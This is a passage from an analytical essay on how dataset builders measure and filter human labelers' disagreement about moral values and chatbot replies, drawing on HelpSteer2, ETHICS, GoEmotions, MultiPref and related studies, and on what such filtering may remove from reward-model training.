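Moral Foundations Theory, another scheme from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Several teams have labeled text or images with it, so we can check whether the same values are labeled inconsistently each time.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) reanalysed 35,108 tweets that 23 trained labelers had marked for the five moral foundations. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was low to moderate for all five, and noticeably lower for loyalty, authority and purity than for care and fairness. They connect this with a finding that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while the other three matter to a smaller part of the population. If that is right, a builder who dropped the categories with the lowest agreement would lose purity and loyalty before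 care and fairness, which is the reverse of what the usual examples of legibility bias suggest.

The ranking of values by agreement differs in other datasets. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgment in language models, agreement between pairs of people (κ) was 0.90 on care, 0.66 on authority and 0.64 on proportionality, and lowest on equality, loyalty and purity. In *MoralCLIP* (2025), where labelers judged images, agreement (α) was 0.417 on care and 0.397 on purity, but only 0.217 on authority and 0.184 on fairness. Authority and purity each rank high in one study and low in another, and only care ranks high in all three.

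How rarely a value appears also affects these results. The *MoralCLIP* labelers reached a consensus about fairness on 94.6% of the images and about care on 85.1%, but α was much lower for fairness. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes the same pattern in tweets. Its three labelers usually agreed about fairness, but a majority of them saw it in only two tweets.

The choice of measure may help to explain why care was labeled so consistently here and caring so inconsistently in the study of posts on X. An average gap, like a percentage, makes rare values look more consistently labeled, while κ and α can make them look less so. A common value can therefore look inconsistent by its average gap even when its α is high. In the tweets that Ren and colleagues studied, labelers marked care in 20% of their judgments, more often than any other foundation, and purity in only 9%. Caring was also among the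 most visible values on X. The definitions differ as well, since Schwartz's caring covers only devotion to people close to oneself.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the labelers' differences followed a pattern. They trained one model to predict labels from the tweet alone and another to predict them from the tweet and the labeler's identity. Adding the labeler's identity raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) from 62.6 to 72.8. The gains in detecting a foundation were about 20 points for authority and purity, but 10 for care and 7 for fairness.

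Some labelers probably do have settled but different ideas of purity. Part of the pattern, though, comes from how readily each labeler uses the label, which may differ even between people who share the same idea of purity. A simpler model that learned only how readily each labeler used each label reached 66.8, and a tally of each labeler's habits worked about as well.

### Agreement about a chatbot's replies

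Noticing that a tweet is about suffering is also a different task from judging whether a reply is kind. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked labelers to score chatbot replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and reported κ at three stages. The last column shows how widely the scores varied.

| Attribute | κ at first | κ after improvements | κ in the final dataset | Standard deviation of scores |
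|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines. For instance, labelers had not known whether to judge a reply's coherence against earlier turns in the conversation. But the builders also kept only the three most similar ratings of each reply and removed labelers who often disagreed with others, so the table doesn't show how much better the labelers understood the task.

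The attributes with the highest κ are also the ones on which replies differed most, because κ, like reliability, depends on how large the labelers' errors are compared with the differences between replies. Suppose random error had a variance of 0.3 for every attribute, and treat the squared standard deviations as the total variance of single ratings. Reliability would then be 1 − 0.3/1.61, or about 0.81, for helpfulness and 1 − 0.3/0.42, or about 0.29, for coherence, even though labelers' errors would be the same size on both. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so most replies were coherent.

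In HelpSteer2, labelers were much more consistent about helpfulness than verbosity, even though helpfulness sounds vaguer. One reason may be that the helpfulness label largely recorded correctness, since the two scores correlated at 0.94. HelpSteer2 has no label for care, dignity or fairness, so it can't show how consistently people would label those.

### Does the inconsistency come from the value or the task?

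How well people agree about a quality can depend on whom they are judging. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), labelers assessed how sentences portrayed people. For trustworthiness, agreement (α) was 0.67 when the sentence was about Donald Trump and 0.50 when it was about Barack Obama. For groups such as women or environmentalists, it did not exceed 0.41 on any quality. Agreement also depended on the quality being judged. For competence, it was poor for everyone, never exceeding 0.38.

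Agreement also depends on the subject and on the question labelers are asked. Labelers of *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a set of Chinese social media posts, had high agreement on about half of its topics, perhaps because those topics were explicitly moral. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "canceling", α was 0.501 when labelers judged stance and 0.222 when they judged acceptability. Perhaps people find it easier to agree on what position someone takes than on whether it is acceptable. If so, the studies of tweets and posts, which mostly ask whether a value is present, may overstate how consistently people would judge the same values in a chatbot's replies.

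Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two labeling formats using the same people and material. They took 720 items from a preference dataset released by Anthropic, each with two replies to the same conversation. Half the items came from the dataset's helpfulness section and half from its harmlessness section. Thirty-three graduate students did the labeling, two for each item, and the researchers deliberately let them decide what "quality" meant. In one format, the students rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw the two replies together, chose the better one or neither, and marked whether the difference was small or large.

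The students agreed about as much overall in both formats, with a weighted κ of 0.48 for the separate ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, but they disagreed about different items. How much they disagreed on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other. The overlap between the most disputed items in each format was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items. A builder who discarded the most disputed items would therefore discard largely different ones depending on the format.

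The students did not agree very well with themselves either. The researchers compared the reply each student had rated higher with the one that student chose when shown both. The κ was 0.50, not much better than the 0.40 between two different people who compared the same replies.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated theirs, they often changed their minds. With only two labelers per item, one changed answer can turn agreement into disagreement, so the list of disputed items might have changed considerably even with the same format. Whichever explanation is right, a single round of labeling by two people is a poor way to find out which items are contested.

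### What training gains and what it may define away

Experienced labelers tend to agree more. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people judged 150 passages, about half of which contained moralizing language. Three were researchers who had worked on the project for more than a year, and two were student assistants with a few months' experience. The researchers, who knew the definitions best, agreed with each other most.

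In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers classified items in Anthropic's preference data by the values they express, such as empathy, justice or the search for information. They first held several rounds of discussion and trial labeling, using a shared codebook that listed the values and what each one covers. Then they labeled the same 200 items independently and reached an α of 0.85.

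This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.201 for posts on X, because assigning a category is a different task from rating 19 values, and the two figures are different statistics. It also covers the whole scheme, so the team may have agreed more about requests for information than about justice. Still, it makes it hard to argue that value labels are inherently inconsistent. Much of the disagreement among less prepared labelers may come from ambiguous words such as "humility", which can mean modesty or awe at the size of the universe, and labelers can resolve that by discussing which meaning is intended.

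The same conversation can also hide a real difference of opinion. Suppose the builders comparing replies to the grieving user write in their codebook that a kind reply acknowledges the loss before turning to practical matters. All five labelers can apply this rule, and they now all choose reply A. The two who thought B was kinder still think so, but they are following the rule, and the dataset records a unanimous judgment about kindness. A filter that removes examples that labelers disagree on won't remove this one.

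The five researchers could have reached an α of 0.85 by convincing one another about what counts as empathy, or by settling on a convention so that they could get on with the work. A second team could help determine which happened by writing its own codebook from the same general definitions and labeling the same 200 items. Agreement between the two teams would reflect something in the conversations, whereas agreement only within each team would reflect its codebook.

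## What have datasets removed because people disagreed?

Dataset builders have removed disagreement at every stage, from choosing topics to averaging the final scores. Several recorded what they removed and why. Their records confirm the second claim behind legibility bias, that builders select for consistency, but the builders often removed something other than a value like care or fairness.

### Topics and scenarios

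The most explicit case is ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict people's moral judgments. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues describe how they avoided disagreement before they had any labels to compare. They asked crowdworkers to write about one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment because they were "not interested in having models classify ambiguous moral dilemmas". For questions about well-being, workers ranked events by how pleasant a typical American would find them, which kept out most differences in personal taste.

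Other workers then labeled the scenarios again, and the team kept those that met these conditions:

| Part of ETHICS | People judging each scenario | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties and short everyday scenarios | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Virtues | 3 workers | All 3 agree whether a trait fits |
| Well-being | 7 workers | A majority agrees with every comparison in the set |
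| Long everyday scenarios, from Reddit | At least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes for one verdict |

The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team also removed highly political or sexual posts to limit bias.

The five-worker rule removes less disagreement than it seems to. If exactly half of all people think an act is wrong, at least four of five random workers will still agree 37.5% of the time, and the scenario will pass. (The chance is half that if the workers also have to agree with whoever wrote the scenario.) If people divide 80 to 20, about 74% of scenarios would pass. The dataset then gives these scenarios the same kind of label as scenarios everybody agrees on. The Reddit rule is much stricter, since a post that divides people evenly has almost no chance of getting 95 out of 100 votes for one verdict.

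Hendrycks and colleagues kept some of the contested cases. They collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which votes were split, and tested whether three models could tell them apart from the clear ones. In one post, someone had accepted a promotion without talking to their girlfriend, though it would tie them to a town she wanted to leave. The best of the models, all from 2020 or earlier, scored 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

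This separate set contains only posts on which between 40% and 60% of votes agreed. A post on which 75% of voters gave the same verdict is therefore in neither set, because the main set requires stronger agreement. Many ordinary moral disagreements probably have a similar split, with a clear majority and a substantial minority.

ETHICS still covers fairness, with about 27,000 examples on justice. Some are about whether someone has a reasonable excuse for treating a person differently. But the filter removed the cases where people disagree about what fairness requires. A model could do well on the remaining examples without being able to handle a dispute over affirmative action, and a builder who checked only the list of topics would not notice.

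The team had some evidence that their consensus was more than a local convention. They asked ten workers in India to label each short everyday scenario in the test set, and the majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect many mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. The result supports their claim that the scenarios are mostly uncontroversial, at least among English speakers who do such work online. But it can't show how far people in the two countries agree about morality in general, because the team had already removed the scenarios that divided the original workers.

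Hendrycks and colleagues also meant ETHICS as a test. They describe it as a way to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", since it is large enough to test a model but too small to teach it morality. In the documentation, they warn against using it for moral dilemmas or wherever people disagree significantly. If developers follow that advice, leaving out hard cases limits what the test can measure but doesn't directly harm a chatbot. But Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that models with such knowledge would eventually help to steer chatbots.

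By contrast, DailyDilemmas, a dataset from 2024, has no right answers. Each item describes an everyday dilemma, two possible actions and the values that favour each. Developers can use it to find out which values a model puts first. But without right answers, they can't use it to score a model's accuracy, which is partly why builders who want such a score look for consensus.

### Categories

Removing a category has a larger effect than removing a scenario, because labelers can no longer record that quality at all. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions*, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions. They first tested their list on about 5,000 comments in two pilot rounds, in which labelers could also suggest missing emotions. They then removed boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness. They explain that labelers either rarely chose these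 emotions or disagreed about them, because they were too similar to others or too difficult to detect in text. They give this explanation for all five together, so it is not clear how many were removed because of disagreement.

Alon and Ko (2021), two Google engineers, say in an announcement also called *GoEmotions* that the team considered 56 emotions. The team names only five that it removed. One other, ecstasy, became excitement. More than twenty are unaccounted for, some of which may have been merged with others or may only have been suggested by a labeler.

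None of the five removed emotions is a moral value. Heartbroken is the most relevant to the user whose father died, but the team kept grief and sadness. It also kept caring, which the guidelines define as "displaying kindness and concern for others". The team used the same pilot rounds to add emotions it had not anticipated, including remorse and relief, because labelers had asked for them or the comments seemed to express them.

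Demszky and colleagues also kept some categories with low agreement. The table shows agreement in the final dataset for five of the 27 emotions, and how well a model trained on the data detected each (the F1 score, here from 0 to 1).

| Emotion | Correlation between one labeler and the others | κ | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.645 | 0.749 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.78 |
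| Caring | 0.237 | 0.252 | 0.39 |
| Relief | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.15 |
| Grief | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.00 |

Grief has the lowest agreement among labelers of all 27 emotions. It is also the rarest, with about a thirtieth as many examples as admiration, and that alone may explain why the model never learned to detect it. Before training the model, the team also dropped every label that only one labeler had chosen. This rule removes more labels from categories that labelers seldom agree on, so a category can stay on the list and still lose many of its examples.

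Gratitude seems easier to label than grief partly because of vocabulary. Grateful people usually write "thanks", and few words mark grief as reliably. Demszky and colleagues suggest that emotions like grief may need more context, and their labelers had no information about a comment's author or forum. Diffuse values are hard to label for a similar reason.

The team also acknowledges that agreement in the final dataset was high partly because they chose categories that labelers found easy to interpret. This is a sensible way to build a usable tool, but it makes the agreement figures partly circular, like those for HelpSteer3-Preference.

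### Labelers

Choosing labelers by their answers can remove a point of view before labeling begins. OpenAI chose labelers partly this way for InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies by quality, and OpenAI's researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote sample replies, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This last part favoured variety, because the researchers wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech across a broad range of areas. They made the final selection subjectively, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off on both flagging and ranking.

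A 75% cut-off leaves some room for dissent, but it can't distinguish dissent from carelessness. A test might have 100 comparisons, 80 with a fairly obvious answer and 20 that depend on a contested value. A careful candidate who matches the researchers on 72 of the 80 but disagrees with them about the contested value might match them on none of the other 20, and fail with a score of 72. A careless candidate who matches them on only 60 of the 80 but shares their view of the contested value might match them on 15 of the other 20, and pass with a score of 75.

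OpenAI also collected some judgments that it may not have used in training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents on six families of models, notes that the InstructGPT labelers recorded whether each reply denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgment. Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of these labels in training the reward model, which learned from the overall rankings. If OpenAI didn't use them, it left out a judgment close to what people mean by dignity for a reason unrelated to disagreement.

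Other builders have screened labelers more strictly. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle value dilemmas in daily life, required labelers to have a master's degree, "no obvious value biases", and a κ of at least 0.75 with expert labels on 50 examples. With two equally common answers, that would mean matching the experts on about 44 of the 50. This screening is reasonable if labelers are identifying which values a dilemma involves, but much less so if they are judging which value should take priority.

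For HH-RLHF, an early dataset of conversations, Anthropic mostly picked the most prolific of a group of experienced crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement, according to Chalkidis. It also let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, hoping this would make the data more diverse. As a result, it is hard to tell which of the unusual answers are careless.

Dataset builders can test for carelessness directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which built a preference dataset to capture differences between people, removed more than 350 labelers for failing quality checks. In the training phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and anyone who failed two or more was removed. Labelers worked in groups of 500 from one country and language, and a group could not start the main task until its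 members had collectively passed at least 85% of the tests. In the main phase, labelers had to justify 28% of their choices in their own words. Someone with an unpopular idea of kindness can pass all of these checks. The checks take more work than comparing answers, since somebody has to write the tests and read the justifications, and they may miss an attentive labeler who has misunderstood the task.

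### Pairs of replies

Preference datasets are the most direct route from a labeler's judgment to a chatbot's behaviour, so their filters matter most for the hypothesis. HelpSteer2 had much the same filter as HelpSteer3-Preference, applied to each reply's helpfulness score. If the first three labelers' scores differed by more than 2 points, the builders added two more labelers. They removed the pair if the three closest scores for either reply still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

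In a presentation of the dataset, Wang and colleagues give an example of how the builders remove outliers. If five labelers score a reply 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 0.8, but the builders discard the 4 as an outlier and record 0. The 4 is quite likely a mistake, but the rule would also discard it if that labeler had noticed something the others missed.

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues say early tests convinced them that agreement was crucial for training. They acknowledge that labelers may disagree because a question is subjective or because their preferences differ. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data, and accepted the loss of some legitimate differences as a side effect. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave "overly subjective" tasks as a reason for the limit, so subjectivity itself had become grounds for removal.

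As with HelpSteer3-Preference, a reply with five valid scores should always pass the 2-point rule, because at least three scores must be close enough together. If the builders chose the three scores separately for each reply, the pairs they removed must have had fewer than five usable scores, perhaps because the company managing the labelers had rejected some scores. Otherwise, the builders must have required the same three people to agree on both replies. Either way, whether a pair was removed depended on more than how much people disagreed about it.

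The builders excluded about half of all individual judgments, but disagreement between labelers on one item accounts for only part of this. Each sample had 3.41 labelers on average, so the two rules, which keep three judgments for 90% of the samples, would remove only about a fifth of the judgments. Much of the rest was presumably removed in quality reviews, or when the company discarded the work of labelers it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The excluded half therefore includes an unknown amount of bad work.

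In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later obtained and published the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2, including some of the samples its filter had removed. They inferred which reply each labeler preferred from the difference between the labeler's two scores. Labelers preferred different replies in 24% of the pairs. Even if every removed pair was among these, at least about 15% of the published pairs would have contained a disagreement before the builders selected and averaged the scores. The weighted κ for these preferences was 0.389, while the builders report 0.791 for helpfulness. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a difference between two scores is noisier than either score, but they give an idea of how much cleaner the published data looks.

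The team then sorted a sample of the disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each. In HelpSteer2, 44% involved the length of the replies and 32% their format, such as lists or headings. About a quarter involved errors, and 22% involved an ambiguous prompt. These figures include many disagreements in pairs that the builders kept, so the removed 10% may look different. Still, they suggest that an agreement filter on ordinary chatbot conversations mostly removes disputes about style and unclear requests.

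This counts against the simplest version of legibility bias, in which the filter mainly removes examples involving care and dignity. But the scheme Zhang and colleagues used has no category for kindness or respect, so a disagreement over whether a paragraph of condolence is warm or tiresome could easily be classified as one about length.

None of the sampled HelpSteer2 disagreements concerned safety, compared with 16% in MultiPref, the other dataset in the study. This may be because HelpSteer2's guidelines required labelers to flag unsafe content, including bias and stereotyping. The builders of HelpSteer3-Preference went further and filtered out prompts and replies with such content. A reward model trained on that dataset is therefore trained on few comparisons between a demeaning reply and a respectful one, even if every labeler would have agreed on which was better. Handling disagreement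 better would not add these comparisons, because the safety filter excludes them.

### Close calls

Some filters remove pairs because the replies are too similar, not because people disagreed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's labelers chose the better of two replies and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained on the pairs with one of the two stronger ratings and discarded the others as too similar, a practice it had carried over from Llama 2. HH-RLHF similarly excludes comparisons with the weakest preference rating, according to Chalkidis.

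A single labeler can trigger a filter of this kind. The filter also catches many unstable judgments, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* confirmed their "slightly better" choices after three days much less often than their "much better" ones. But it can miss strong disagreements. In 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of the MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, some labelers significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. If only one of those labelers had judged the pair, it would have passed Meta's filter as a clear preference.

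Filtering out pairs that labelers rate as close may do more damage to diffuse values. Suppose both replies to the grieving user give the right deadline, and one is slightly warmer throughout. All five labelers might prefer the warmer reply but rate it only "slightly better", so the filter would remove the pair even though they agree. If one reply gave the wrong deadline, labelers would more often rate the other "significantly better", and the pair would stay in.

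The problem probably grows as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs rated as nearly the same rose sharply over successive rounds of labeling, because better models produced replies that were harder to choose between. Once most replies are competent, a builder who keeps only the clear wins would discard a growing share of the comparisons decided by tone or tact. Meta partly addressed this by giving labelers more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved. More complex prompts make differences in ability easier to find, but there is no particular reason to expect the same for differences in kindness.

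Excluding ties when training a reward model on HelpSteer3-Preference probably removes a larger share of the multilingual data than of the English conversations and code. Labelers of the multilingual data mostly gave scores near zero, while the other labelers more often gave clear preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that a different company had trained the multilingual labelers to give more cautious answers, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation implies that people who speak Korean or French have weaker preferences.

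Meta handled disagreement differently when the judges were machines. It used a reward model and an earlier version of Llama 3 to score possible replies for Llama 3 to imitate, and their scores often disagreed. Meta kept a reply if either model rated it highly, because this found more of the good examples in an internal test. Dataset builders could apply the same rule to people by keeping a reply that any of several careful labelers found kind, though they would also keep more mistakes.

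### Principles

Anthropic trains its models partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers then selected statements by consensus across groups that tended to vote differently from each other. Leaving out a contested principle has a wider effect than dropping one pair of replies from a dataset, because the principle is then missing from the whole constitution.

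One way to measure consensus across groups is to multiply the shares of each group that agree, so a statement with majority support can still score low. Suppose there are 800 voters in one group and 200 in another, and 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one support a statement. It has 82% support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement with 75% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher score, about 0.56. This method stops a large group from imposing a principle on a small one, but it also gives either group something close to a veto, even over principles that the other considers essential.

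The process added at least one value that the developers seem to have overlooked. A later version of Anthropic's constitution, for Claude 3, has a principle that encourages respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from this experiment, in which participants wanted AI systems to understand people with disabilities and adapt to them. A test of consensus only selects from the proposals it receives, and asking the public brought in one that had broad support but wasn't on the original list. Selecting for agreement can therefore broaden a set of values if the developers also let a wider range of people propose them.

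### Minority answers

Dataset builders can keep an item but drop the judgments of labelers who disagreed with the majority. Zhang and colleagues describe combining several labelers' answers by majority vote as standard practice before training a reward model.

If a minority of people hold a consistent view, majority voting removes it more thoroughly as the number of labelers grows. Suppose that 20% of labelers always prefer brief condolences, the other 80% always prefer long ones, and the builder assigns labelers at random:

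| Labelers per item | Share of final labels that favour brief condolences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |

With one labeler per item, the minority view appears in the data about as often as people hold it, though it looks like noise. When five labelers decide by majority vote, it almost disappears. Adding labelers helps if the 20% of labels that dissent are random errors, as with averages in the Spearman–Brown formula. But if those labels come from people with a settled opinion, it makes the data worse, because the result looks like near-unanimous support for long condolences.

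Such disagreements matter for safety. One MultiPref prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects the idea, and the other suggests some methods. In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, both replies were refusals, and labelers disagreed about which refusal was better. A majority vote settles each of these disagreements for everyone. A chatbot sometimes needs a single policy, but a vote among four or five labelers is an odd way to choose it.

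### What builders disclose

Outsiders can rarely check what a filter removed. GoEmotions is an exception, because Demszky and colleagues released every comment with every labeler's answers, including about 4,000 comments on which labelers disagreed. They thought these difficult cases would be useful for research. HelpSteer2 is another, because Zhang and colleagues later published the individual judgments with the support of the dataset's builders. According to the ETHICS documentation, the team did not save the raw data, so nobody can check which scenarios about justice or duty the workers disagreed on.

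Much less is known about the data behind the most widely used chatbots. Chalkidis looked for information on filtering in documents up to August 2025 and found none for preference data in Google's Gemini and Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI said it filtered InstructGPT's data for personal information, duplicates and length, but gave no further details for GPT-4. For Llama 4, Meta said only that it used classifiers to select "high-quality" prompts and responses. Most of what Chalkidis could report came from the earliest documents on each model family, and later ones mostly covered test results and new abilities. Of the six families, only Anthropic's Claude had a published human preference dataset, HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022 and contains roughly 160,000 comparisons.

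## When is it right to discard a disagreement?

The case for filtering out disputed items starts from the fact that people disagree about chatbot replies for many reasons, few of them moral. A builder who discards these items may therefore lose very little.

### What labelers disagree about

In MultiPref, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, four labelers judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. They disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs, even though the team did not count pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. A disagreement can fall into several of the team's ten categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

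| Cause | Share of MultiPref disagreements |
|---|---|
| Length | 38% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% |
| Format | 20% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% |
| Taste, as in poems or stories | 14% |
| Errors | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Labelers disagreed about which of two replies was better, one 356 words long and the other 53. A builder who drops this pair loses almost nothing, because some users want the long answer and some the short one, and the labels don't show which the next user will want.

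Zhang and colleagues regard most of these disagreements as real differences in taste and don't think they should be filtered out as noise. But filtering can be defended even if the differences are real, because a taste for long answers is not a matter of care, dignity or fairness. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The team developed its categories, which don't include one for kindness, from 100 disagreements in each dataset. When three of the researchers classified 50 more from each, they agreed only moderately about the causes (κ was 0.59 for MultiPref).

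Keeping disputed pairs in the training data doesn't ensure that a standard reward model will reflect the disagreement. Ideally, the model would give two replies similar scores when people are divided over them. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. When labelers agreed on the better reply, the model scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 0.86 when most labelers called the pair a tie. When some labelers strongly preferred one reply and others the opposite, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

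The team also tested whether a small gap could identify the strongly divided pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. All the standard reward models, including two larger existing ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on each labeler's answer separately, instead of the majority's, did not help. So a builder who keeps divided pairs and trains in the usual way gets a model that scores one side higher by about as much as if everyone had agreed. That is a reason either to discard the pairs or to change the training.

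### Labelers who contradict themselves

Some labels may not record an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were close to random, which suggested that many people had no opinion but answered anyway. Answers also shift considerably when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option, which labelers often don't have.

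Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same reply more than once:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A **constructed preference** is one that people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
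- A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the procedure or a lapse of attention. A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 from the same person.
- A **genuine preference** reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

To estimate how common contradictions are, the team looked for people who had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Items counted as similar if a text-comparison program gave their prompts a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical.

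Neither percentage measures only self-contradiction. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two replies differed, so it may have been reasonable to score them differently. A check in the paper's appendix applies the same threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM cases and gives 54.9%, but that pool may include many different replies to the same prompt.

The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For instance, they expected a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils to score higher than one about how it records grades. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were cases in which someone rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

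The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. There, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor. One person rated one version of the reactor request at 100 and the other at 0. (The first version scored 15 points higher on average, so people may have noticed a difference that the researchers did not.)

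The team classified only 44 contradictions, in each of which one person had given different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. It counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and the like, all classified as non-attitudes. Only four were about values, and none of those was a non-attitude. This pattern is partly built in, because the researchers identified non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. The 44 cases are a good reason to remove greetings from a preference dataset, but they are very weak evidence that people have no opinions about values such as dignity.

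Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent labelers reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this test they measured inconsistency differently, by how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five labelers from the more consistent half and compared their majority verdict with that of five drawn from everyone. In the appendix, the verdict reversed on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

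People who judge requests mainly by topic will score as more consistent on this measure than people who distinguish mild from serious requests within a topic. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the data too permissive. But the filter may equally have removed people with a more lenient view, and we can't tell which happened without an independent measure of harm. A builder who filters labelers for consistency should at least check whether those who remain hold different opinions from those removed.

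### Does filtering produce better models?

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a mathematical argument for dropping close calls. Suppose 95% of people would prefer the first reply in one pair, and 55% in another. Most datasets record only a winner, so training treats both preferences as unanimous. The first label is off by 5 percentage points and the second by 45. More labelers would reveal the true split, but estimating it to within 10 points at 95% confidence would take up to 97 labelers per pair.

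If *p* is the share of people who would prefer the recorded winner, the mean squared error that one-winner labels introduce into training is proportional to:

Var(*p*) + (1 − mean of *p*)²

If half the pairs in a dataset have 95% agreement and half have 55%, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.04. Adding the squared gap between the mean and 1, which is 0.0625, gives an error of 0.1025. If the builder drops the 55% pairs, the error falls to 0.0025, about a fortieth of what it was. But the formula doesn't count what a model could have learned from the dropped pairs. A dataset that covered only spelling would have zero error if every pair had complete agreement.

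Lin and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset. They trained a reward model on the data, used it to score both replies in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest score gaps. Then they trained new reward models on these pairs and used those models to train chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the chatbots' replies with the replies that the dataset's labelers had preferred. The table shows how often the chatbots won, giving the best result among several subset sizes.

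| Chatbot | All data | Random subset | Large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

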